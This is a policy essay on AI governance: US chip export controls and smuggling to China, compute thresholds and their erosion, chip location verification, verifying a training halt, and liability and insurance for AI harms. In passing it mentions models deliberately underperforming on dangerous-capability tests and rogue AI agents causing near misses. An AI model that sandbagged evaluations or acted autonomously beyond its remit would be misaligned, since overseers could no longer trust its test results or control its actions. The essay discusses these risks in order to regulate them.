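China's domestic production has not filled the gap. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Some private estimates were several times higher, partly because Huawei had a stock of parts that TSMC had made before the loophole closed. In an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire calculated that Huawei's AI chips would have about 5% of the combined computing power of Nvidia's in 2025 and 2% in 2027, because Huawei's output would grow more slowly than Nvidia's. McGuire helped to make the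 policy he assessed, though his calculation uses Huawei's published plans.

In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to infer the number from court cases, press reports and online sellers. Huawei's best chip in 2025 was about four-fifths as fast as Nvidia's H100. If the median is right and most of the smuggled chips were H100s or similar, smugglers brought in almost as much computing power in 2024 as Huawei could produce in 2025 by Kessler's estimate.

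That would make enforcement as valuable as another round of restrictions, but enforcement has been weak. For a long time, BIS had only one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. A few dozen more inspectors would cost very little compared with the value of the chips, and funding them is less controversial than a new ban.

The models themselves show a smaller gap than the hardware. Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, and Stanford's survey found their scores almost level in March 2026. A rough calculation suggests that this is less than the chip shortage alone would cause. Epoch's researchers have estimated that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year. A developer with less computing power can wait for methods to improve, and the wait is

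delay in years = ln(rival's computing power ÷ own computing power) ÷ ln(3)

A developer with a fifth of a rival's computing power faces a delay of about 18 months. A seven-month delay corresponds to having a little over half as much. Chinese developers are evidently making up some of the difference in other ways. They can put more of their chips into a few training runs, read American research, and use "distillation", which means collecting a rival model's answers in bulk and training a new model on them. The defence bill would also give the government 210 days to decide whether to put those who run networks of fake accounts for distillation on an export blacklist.

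Chinese developers say that chips limit them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In December 2025, DeepSeek's paper on its V3.2 model attributed the model's narrower world knowledge to less training computation. In January 2026, Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at under 20%. These developers may exaggerate the shortage to excuse coming second, but admitting weakness is also awkward for a company trying to attract customers.

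The controls have probably set China's best models back by some months, and have probably done more to limit how many people and companies can use those models. The second effect gets less attention because tests of model quality don't measure it. It could matter more as developers use large teams of AI agents, since every agent needs computing power for as long as it runs.

### Does slowing China lower catastrophic risk?

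The main argument that export controls reduce catastrophic risk is that a lead over China gives American developers time. If a Chinese rival is seven months behind, an American company can spend two of those months testing a dangerous model and still be ahead. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued along these lines for strict chip controls, which would benefit his company commercially.

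American companies mostly race one another, which weakens the case for export controls. A lead over DeepSeek gives OpenAI little freedom to wait if Anthropic or Google would release first. While the controls were in force, the large American developers weakened or dropped their promises to pause near danger points. The controls give companies time, but another measure, such as a federal power to block releases, would have to make them use it. The controls do make such a measure easier to defend politically, because a common objection to strict American rules, that China would overtake, is less convincing the further behind Chinese developers are.

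Export controls can also delay the spread of dangerous capabilities through Chinese models. Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. When a closed American model learns to find serious software flaws, a downloadable model will probably be able to do the same some months later. Each month the controls add to that gap lets hospitals and software companies fix more of those flaws before criminals can download such a model. This may be the best safety argument for the controls, but the delay is temporary, and the argument fails if someone steals the American weights or an American company publishes a similar model.

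The United States could also use the controls in negotiations with China, which might accept inspections of its largest training runs in return for better chips. The United States could then enforce the deal by stopping sales. So far, though, it has eased the controls in return for a share of Nvidia's revenue and asked for nothing on safety. The AI Overwatch Act would make the controls more durable but less useful in negotiations, because it would require officials to deny every licence above the limit. A president who reached an agreement with China in 2027 could not offer Blackwell chips without going back to Congress.

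Critics reply that the controls make the race worse. When the controls began, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States must keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips. Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that they will be left behind unless they hurry, and hurrying makes developers skip tests. A developer short of chips may also cut safety work before it cuts training. It is hard to tell how much of China's urgency comes from the controls, because its government had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal by 2015, seven years before the first controls.

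Huang told Congress that China should be able to buy older chips so that it stays dependent on American technology. The idea is sensible in principle, since every H200 sold in China replaces a sale by Huawei. But when the H20 came back on sale in 2025, China's government discouraged companies from buying it. Huawei's sales are also limited more by SMIC's production capacity than by demand, so a few more Nvidia chips would not slow it much. The restrictions on chipmaking equipment hold back Chinese production more directly, so the Match Act might matter more in the long run than the ban on Blackwell sales.

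Those restrictions will not work forever. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, though it had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Once China can produce enough advanced chips, the United States loses the ability to slow it down. The United States also loses a way to verify an AI agreement, because nobody outside China would know how many chips there were. If the controls cause China to reach that point two years sooner, they gain months of delay now but give up the ability to slow China later, when models may be more dangerous.

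The balance of these arguments depends mostly on how the extra time is used. Suppose, using invented figures, that chip controls remove 3% of catastrophic risk if governments and companies use the delay to make AI safer, and add 1% if they use it only to race. The controls then reduce risk on average if the chance that the delay is used for safety is above 25%, and increase it if the chance is lower. Few people who have watched both American industry and Congress in 2026 would be very confident that the chance is far from 25%. A campaigner who wants to prevent a catastrophe, rather than to keep America ahead, may therefore do more by improving how the lead is used than by trying to lengthen it.

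## Computing-power thresholds and chip tracking

Governments can also use chips to regulate AI without denying them to anyone. One method is to impose extra duties on any developer that trains a model with computing power above a set threshold. Another is to track where the chips are. Both are forms of compute governance, which means steering AI development by monitoring or restricting chips and the computing done on them. Some researchers want to combine the two to verify an international limit on training, or a complete halt.

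### Why computing power

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues gave four reasons why governments can control computing power more easily than data or algorithms, the other two inputs to AI development. First, large amounts of computing power are detectable. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs roughly 150 megawatts, about as much electricity as 120,000 American homes. Second, computing power is excludable, since a supplier can refuse to sell someone a chip, while nobody can take back a published algorithm. Third, officials can measure it by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. Fourth, few firms make advanced chips, so officials have few places to watch.

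Regulators ultimately care about what a model can do, and the computing power used to train it is only a rough guide to that. The main advantage of this measure is that developers know roughly how much computing power they will use before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model.

### Three thresholds and a sum

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first major computing-power threshold. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planning to, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large clusters (equivalent to about 100,000 H100s) had to report their size and location. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the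 order on January 20, 2025. The reporting requirement ended at about the time companies reached the threshold, since Epoch AI estimates that the first released model above it was xAI's Grok 3, which came out a month later.

| Rule | Training compute | What it triggers | Who can move the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA | Reports to the Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary |
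| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Duties for models with systemic risk | European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Duties of a frontier developer | State legislature |

The European threshold creates only a presumption. A developer can argue that a model above it is harmless, and the Commission can add a model below it.

A common rule of thumb for estimating training compute is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

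Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

This is just under the American threshold of 10^26 operations and almost ten times the European one. Training on another 1.7 trillion tokens would take the model over the American threshold. Further training that used 5 × 10^24 operations would also do so if the law counts it, as California's does. A developer that wanted to avoid the duties could easily stop training before it reached the threshold.

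Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and estimates of training compute count only that fraction. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took an estimated 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the European Union's threshold, yet it was one of the best models in the world when DeepSeek released it in December 2024.

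### What wears a threshold down

Better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) cites estimates that algorithms improve threefold to sixtyfold per year. The computing needed to match a model that now takes 10^26 operations would fall below 10^25 in a little over two years at the low estimate and in about seven months at the high one. Even at the low estimate, three years of improvement would have let developers match a model at Biden's 10^26 threshold with 3.7 × 10^24 operations, close to what DeepSeek used for V3.

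Limits on computing might slow this progress a little, because researchers need chips to test new methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3, and found that a team limited to eight H100s could have developed about half of them. Restricting only large clusters would therefore leave much of the research unaffected.

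Distillation needs even less computing power. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 answers, most of them from its much larger R1 model, and the small model became far better at mathematics. If the answers averaged 10,000 tokens, the training took about 1.5 × 10^21 operations, less than a six-thousandth of the European threshold. Someone still had to train the large model first, so a threshold can cover that developer, but it will miss anyone who copies the model's abilities through distillation.

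Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the developer's software rewards good answers, can also add a lot of ability with little computing power. DeepSeek reported using about 147,000 chip-hours to turn V3 into R1, roughly 5% of what it had used to train V3. Developers have since scaled up this stage, which makes the 6 × parameters × tokens rule less useful. Much of the work is generating attempts, which takes about two operations per parameter per token rather than six. A law also has to specify whether attempts the developer discards count.

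The hardest gap to close concerns the computing used to run a model. A model can do better by reasoning for longer, or by trying a problem many times and keeping the best answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a model that does this might need only 10^24 training operations to reach a capability that takes 10^26 in a model that answers in one pass. None of the existing thresholds the paper compares counts this computing. Yet developers were already using about four times as much computing to run models as to train them, according to a ratio cited in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025).

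The extra cost recurs with every use, so a company with a hundred million customers can't afford to spend a hundred times as much on each answer, but a terrorist group might need only a few. Barnett offers the partial reassurance that dangerous amounts of reasoning may need a large cluster, which officials could watch anyway.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who concludes that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She is right if a law relies on the threshold alone to determine whether a model is dangerous. But a law can also use the threshold only to decide whom to question, and an occasional error then does much less harm.

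### Repairs and their costs

One fix is to regulate companies instead of models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, with spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger. SB 53 and the federal FRONTIER Act already do this in part by testing revenue or spending. A company can't avoid such rules by splitting its computing between training and use, and the rules can cover models it never releases. But a spending trigger misses a small firm that distils a dangerous model from someone else's. It also creates room for accounting disputes, such as whether the cost of a data centre counts if the company rents half of it out.

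A regulator could instead test each model's abilities directly. Good tests would deal with every kind of erosion at once. But tests for dangerous abilities are expensive, and a model may deliberately underperform on them. The tests also come after training, when a thief may already have copied the weights.

A computing threshold could make testing cheaper by limiting which models are tested. If developers released 500 notable models a year, ten of them dangerous, and a thorough test cost $2 million, testing them all would cost $1 billion. A threshold that picked out 40 models, including nine of the ten dangerous ones, would cut that to $80 million. If distillation and better algorithms then pushed half of the dangerous models below the threshold, the same $80 million of testing would find at most five. The threshold would still save money, but it would need a backup, such as a power to demand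 tests of any model that scores above a certain level on cheap public benchmarks.

The simplest fix is to update the threshold regularly. If the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, legislators would have to cut the threshold by the same fraction annually to keep catching models of that ability. Each cut would cover more universities and small companies, many with harmless models, and they would object. Epoch AI had already counted more than 30 models above the European threshold by June 2025. An agency can update a threshold much faster than a legislature can. The FRONTIER Act gives an agency that job but would not let it lower the threshold.

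*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes scoring a model by a weighted sum of the logarithm of its training compute and the logarithm of the compute used to run it. With equal weights, a model trained with a hundredth of the compute would score the same if it used a hundred times as much compute per task. The formula suits research better than law because the developer controls only the training, and the same model would score differently for every user.

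### How to check where a chip is

Computing-power thresholds depend largely on companies reporting honestly. Checking where chips are located is a way to verify something physical. Export control officials also want location checks because smugglers move chips to China, which is a more immediate concern. The leading method estimates a chip's location from the time a signal takes to travel.

1. The designer gives each chip a secret digital key and an update to its built-in software, so that the chip can respond to checks.
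2. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it, which proves which chip replied.
4. The landmark measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance.
5. Other landmarks repeat the check, and their results together narrow down the area. If the chip does not reply or cannot be where its owner says it is, officials investigate.

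The calculation in the fourth step is

maximum distance = round-trip delay × signal speed ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that responds to a landmark server in Singapore within four milliseconds must be within 400 kilometres of it. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres away, so a response from there would take at least 38 milliseconds, or 25 even at the speed of light in a vacuum. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by adding a delay, but cannot make the signal arrive sooner.

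GPS works less well for locating chips because its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Timing is less precise than GPS but harder to fake, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's 2024 paper *Location Verification for AI Chips*. In a 2022 study, Kohls and colleagues used similar methods to locate computers with a median error of under 100 kilometres. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China. But Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, so chips in northern Vietnam would need closer landmarks or a visit. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, good accuracy worldwide would take fewer than 500 landmarks.

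Estimates of the cost of chip tracking have risen. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Grunewald and Fist's median estimate was that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, which would be worth over $4 billion at about $30,000 each. A system that cost $50 million a year would be good value if it stopped even a few per cent of that trade.

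### What the Chip Security Act asks for

The annual defence bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. They come from the Chip Security Act. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered a version of it to the House in June, and Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) sets out a timetable:

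- within 210 days, the Commerce Department reports to Congress on which mechanisms it plans to use;
- within 270 days, it proposes regulations;
- within a year, it requires exported data centre chips to have a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them;
- within two years, it assesses whether stronger mechanisms are needed. It then has up to two more years to require them, if it chooses to.

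Instead of a timing check, the department could accept periodic audits at the data centre, or statements from a trusted company, usually an American one, that it still has all its chips. It could also set different requirements for different regions and buyers. CSET gives this flexibility some support, recommending that companies be allowed to try several methods before BIS settles on one. But a weak version of the rule could require little more than paperwork.

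The bill also became weaker as it moved through Congress. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, compared two earlier versions in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* and found that the main deadline had been extended from 180 days to a year. Rehman also points out that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits, so a smuggler could prepare for them. The March 2026 version that Rehman quotes called for a rule requiring someone to tell BIS when a check cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be. In Huizenga's June version, the rule "may include" that duty. Without it, a failed check might never be reported to anyone who could act on it.

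Congress has therefore left most of the important decisions to the officials who write the regulations. These regulations are a promising area for a technical specialist to work on, because the text would be open for public comment within nine months and few people understand both chips and export law.

### Evasion and objections

A smuggler could try to steal a chip's key, tamper with its software or compromise a landmark. These attacks are difficult, and good engineering can make them harder, but disconnecting the chip is much easier. A chip that stops responding is suspicious, but chips also go offline because of repairs, power cuts and secure networks with no internet connection. If officials tracked two million chips and 0.5% went offline each month for innocent reasons, they would have 10,000 cases a month to explain. BIS has too few inspectors abroad to visit them all. CSET concludes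 that timing checks would generate useful leads and raise smugglers' costs, but only alongside physical inspections. It also concludes that advocates have given too little attention to the method's shortcomings.

CSET also wants a single body to know where every chip should be, even after several resales, and an independent organisation to run the servers. Otherwise a seller could lose track of a chip once its customer resells it, and the servers might be run by a company that is checking its own customers and has a stake in the result. Huizenga's text permits a central record of chips and their users but does not require one.

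A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A timing check therefore would not detect the rentals that BIS restricted in November. Officials would need records of customers and perhaps of the work itself, which is far more intrusive.

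In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not answer MIT Technology Review's questions. It already sells a monitoring tool that can show customers which country their chips may be in, so the claim that tracking is infeasible looks weak, although it is harder to build a tool that works when the owner tries to fake a chip's location.

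Nvidia publicly objects on security grounds and wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill explicitly forbids such features. This is a slight overstatement, because Huizenga's text says that nothing in the section may be construed to direct the Commerce Secretary to require a kill switch or a mechanism that disables a chip outside an approved area. The same clause leaves the Secretary's other export control powers intact, so a later Secretary might try to impose a kill switch under a different law.

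The main privacy risk is a central list of where every advanced chip is and who uses it. Such a list would be valuable to a spy or saboteur, and some customers may buy from Huawei to stay off it. The timing checks themselves do not expose the data a chip is processing. Huizenga's version requires the department to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when it considers stronger mechanisms. It also lets the Secretary waive the requirements, with 30 days' notice to Congress, if they overly burden American competitiveness. Nvidia would probably request a waiver soon after losing a large sale.

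### Verifying a limit or a halt

So far chip tracking serves export controls, which slow one country's developers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, wants governments to be able to use it to stop all of them. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe four ways that governments might respond to advanced AI. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the means to stop frontier development and later use them together. In "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide. "Light-Touch" continues the present approach, and in "Threat of Sabotage" countries hold one another back by threatening to wreck rival projects. Barnett and Scher give each a rating for four risks:

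| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher, who made these ratings, think the present course will probably lead to human extinction. Their ratings also leave out most of what makes a halt unattractive to governments. They list "difficult to implement" as a drawback, but it doesn't raise any of the risk scores. The table mainly shows the share of risk that a halt would remove if it worked, and other scenarios look more tractable once the odds of adoption are included.

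Barnett's 2026 paper explains how verification might work. Countries would ban training above a set amount of computing and move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. Devices or software there would check that nobody was using the chips for banned training, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory. Rival countries would need to be able to check all of this. If they did not trust the monitoring, they could switch the chips off and let one another's inspectors confirm it, but they would then lose the benefits of the AI they already have.

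Each country would first need a list of its existing chips, including those in military buildings, that its rivals believed. Barnett considers new chips much easier to track because so few factories make them. The Chip Security Act would help only a little with the list. Huizenga's version does not cover chips inside the United States, which held about three-quarters of the computing power in Epoch AI's 2025 catalogue, so it would give China almost nothing to verify. It also does not cover chips that Huawei makes.

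Countries would also have to agree on a limit, and proposals differ widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would ban training above a set number of operations. The limit is 10^24 in one, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in the other two. The lowest limit would ban a new model on the scale of DeepSeek's V3. The highest is twice Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train Grok 4, which was released in July 2025.

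The limit of 10^24 FLOP comes from MIRI's proposed agreement, which would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. At 40% of its top speed, such a cluster would take about five years to reach the limit. If algorithms improved threefold a year, after two years the same cluster could get the same result in under seven months. Barnett therefore thinks a halt lasting more than a few months would need limits on AI research as well as on chips. Inspectors might regularly interview leading researchers about their work. Many people who would accept a cap on computing power would see this as an attack on scientific freedom, and a secret state laboratory would be hard to rule out.

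Barnett's plan also assumes that today's models are safe enough to leave running. A model may need tens of thousands of chips to train but only a small cluster to run, and the weights of the largest open models fit into about a terabyte, so nobody could prove to a rival that every copy of a dangerous model was gone. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can do large-scale harm or substantially help to develop one that can. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for hacking a month after the paper appeared, so the assumption that today's models are safe enough may already be out of date for the strongest ones. Governments could still keep others from training stronger models, but they would also have to watch how people use existing ones.

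Barnett classifies most of the political obstacles, such as a refusal to accept inspections, as reversible. Better algorithms and the release of a dangerous model are almost impossible to reverse. This difference is the argument for preparing early. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the major governments will one day want a halt, that a halt would remove half of the catastrophic risk, and that early preparation raises its chance of working from 10% to 50%. The preparation then removes 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 1%, of the risk. These inputs are guesses, and the result falls to 0.1% if preparation raises the chance of success by only four percentage points. Even without a halt, much of the work would help countries that wanted only to slow development or inspect the largest training runs.

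The United States and China are a long way from such an agreement. Officials from the two countries discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people rather than AI should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that when President Trump met Xi in September 2026, the dispute in Washington was over export controls. The two governments have announced no training limits and no inspections of each other's data centres. A modest first step might be for each to declare its largest clusters. The United States would first need to compile its own list, because no federal rule has replaced the revoked Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report those clusters.

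## Liability: making developers pay for harm

Export controls, testing schemes and disclosure laws require officials to decide in advance what companies must do. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, lets a company choose its own precautions and makes it pay if they fail. American judges developed most of this law case by case, long before language models existed, so a victim can already sue an AI developer without a new federal or state statute.

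### What a victim has to prove

Tort law lets an injured person claim money from whoever is legally responsible for the injury. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024) applies it to large-scale harm caused by AI models or by people using them. Victims have a harder case against the developer when another person used the model to do the damage.

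If a terrorist killed people with a pathogen made with a model's help, the victims' families could sue the developer for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. They would have to identify a precaution the developer should have taken, such as a filter its competitors already used, and show that it would probably have stopped the attack. The developer would reply that the terrorist could have found the same instructions elsewhere and that the crime, not the software, caused the deaths. That defence is weaker if the developer could have foreseen the crime, and its own safety tests may show that it did.

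Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. The families could argue that a safer design was available, or that the developer failed to warn users of a danger. Courts developed these rules for physical goods, so it is unclear whether a model counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide. The case later settled, so no higher court ruled on the question.

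Under strict liability, a developer has to pay for harm its model causes even if the developer was careful. Courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and argues that frontier AI development belongs in the same category. But courts rarely add activities to this category, and plaintiffs would still have to prove that the model caused the harm.

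In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan would rather expand negligence in two ways. Courts would compensate purely financial or emotional injury, which negligence law often excludes, when a model acts much like a human committing a serious wrong. They would also borrow the "malfunction doctrine" from product liability, which lets a jury infer a defect without knowing which part failed, as when a new car's steering locks. Because often nobody can explain why a model did something, this second change could help victims more than a switch to strict liability.

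### How the threat of paying works, and where it stops

A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to keep adding precautions until the next one costs more than the harm it would prevent. No regulator has to know what those precautions are, which is an advantage in a field where the best safety methods change every few months and the companies' own engineers understand them best. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) considers this the main reason to prefer liability to detailed regulation.

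Negligence law uses a similar calculation. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a party is careless if it omits a precaution when

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of harm

Under negligence, a court makes this comparison after the accident, one precaution at a time, and rarely asks whether the company should have engaged in the activity at all. Strict liability makes a company pay even for harm that happens after it has taken every reasonable precaution, so it also gives the company a reason to delay or cancel a model it can't make safe.

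Neither rule works fully when the harm is larger than everything the company owns. The figures below are for a company worth $500 billion.

| Harm | Chance | Expected harm to society | Company's expected loss | Share the company bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10% | $100 million | $100 million | All |
| $100 billion | 2% | $2 billion | $2 billion | All |
| $10 trillion | 1% | $100 billion | $5 billion | One twentieth |

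In the last row, the company can lose at most $500 billion, so a 1% chance of disaster gives it an expected loss of $5 billion. Safety work that cost $20 billion and halved that chance would save society $50 billion in expectation but the company only $2.5 billion. A company that cared only about its legal liability would not do the work. Lawyers call a company that cannot pay the full damages "judgment-proof". In the worst cases, there might also be no working court or surviving plaintiff.

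The table also shows that liability can work fully even for large disasters. California's SB 53 counts an incident with $1 billion of property damage as a catastrophe, and the biggest developers could pay for many incidents of that size. A small company that releases a dangerous model is judgment-proof at a much lower level of damage.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* faults current law for requiring victims to prove negligence and for allowing punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. Defendants pay punitive damages on top of compensation. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes using them to charge companies in advance for disasters too large to compensate. After a smaller accident, a company would pay for both the harm it did and the catastrophe its conduct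 might have caused.

In the example above, ordinary liability leaves $95 billion of the expected harm uncovered. If the same conduct would cause ten smaller accidents on average, a court could close the gap by adding $9.5 billion to the damages in each case. But if the conduct had only a 10% chance of causing one smaller accident, the court would have to add $950 billion, nearly twice what the company is worth. The proposal therefore works much better for dangers that produce frequent near misses, as rogue AI agents did in 2026, than for an engineered pandemic that comes without warning.

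Judges would have to estimate the chance that a small accident could have become a huge one, and two honest experts' estimates might differ by a factor of a thousand. The Constitution is also an obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. If a near miss did $100 million of damage, a $9.5 billion punitive award would be 95 times the compensation.

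Punishing near misses could also lead companies to prevent the near misses without doing much about the catastrophic risk, as Weil accepts in the online discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. He proposes making the award depend heavily on how closely the smaller harm and the larger risk rise and fall together, so that a company could reduce what it owes only by reducing the larger risk. This is right in principle, but it requires the judge to estimate another number that researchers cannot yet measure.

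In an economic model by Chen et al., making companies pay more than the harm caused by ordinary accidents can reduce excessive autonomy in AI products and leave society better off, even if it slows research. But when companies in the model can direct research specifically at extreme risks, liability alone cannot produce the best outcome, and regulation that limits those risks can do better.

### Compulsory insurance

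Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models gain dangerous abilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to inspect the developer and charge it more for bad practices before an accident happens, whereas a lawsuit comes afterward.

Nuclear power is the usual precedent. Since 1957, American law has required reactor owners to carry insurance and has limited what they pay after an accident. Owners now also contribute to a shared pool, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a similar system for the largest AI accidents. The developer would be strictly liable up to a cap, nobody else would be liable, and insurance would be compulsory. The cap keeps the risk insurable.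 Although it limits developers' liability, it could still increase what victims receive if set well above a developer's own resources, because bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay.

Insurers could not cover anything close to a worst case. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats about $20 billion as a loss they could feasibly cover entirely or mostly. That is 0.2% of the $10 trillion disaster, and a company worth $500 billion could pay it without insurance. Insurers' inspections would probably matter more than their payouts. An insurer covering the first $20 billion of a 1% risk expects to lose $200 million. Halving the risk would save it $100 million, which is enough to pay for a good team of inspectors but a tiny fraction of what society would gain.

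So far, general insurers have mostly tried to limit their exposure to AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them offer policies that exclude AI-related claims, though AIG said it had no plans at the time to use the exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers worry less about one large claim than about thousands at once, which could happen if many customers relied on the same faulty model.

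A few specialist firms are entering the AI insurance market. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that launched in 2025, audits AI agents against its own standard and arranges cover for those that pass. This arrangement is close to the private inspection that Weil wants, but it mainly concerns businesses that use agents and the ordinary mistakes those agents make. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though another source put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is under 2% of what insurers could feasibly provide.

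### Making executives pay

Some plaintiffs try to hold executives liable as well as companies. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names Sam Altman as a defendant alongside OpenAI. An executive who could lose their own assets has a more personal reason to delay a release than one who risks only the shareholders' money.

But even a billionaire's fortune is far smaller than a frontier company's assets, so personal damages make the judgment-proof problem worse. Companies also usually reimburse their executives' legal costs and buy insurance for them. Prison or a ban from the industry would avoid both difficulties, but prosecutors must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, which is hard when decisions about a model pass through many teams. The most cautious people might also refuse the jobs, which would defeat the rule's purpose.

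### Laws that extend liability or shield companies

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. Both measures would have helped victims prove causation, usually the hardest part of their case. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on it, blamed industry lobbying.

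The EU passed a new Product Liability Directive in 2024, and member states must apply it to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, while American courts are still arguing about whether to do so. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and member states can't cap the total a company pays. However, only individuals can claim, not businesses such as Hugging Face, and only for injury, damaged property or lost data. The directive also probably doesn't cover a model that a company is still testing internally.

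Under California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The company can still dispute causation or argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. The Assembly approved the final bill 78–0 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025). It probably passed so easily because it created no new duty. A year earlier, the governor vetoed SB 1047, which critics had attacked partly over liability.

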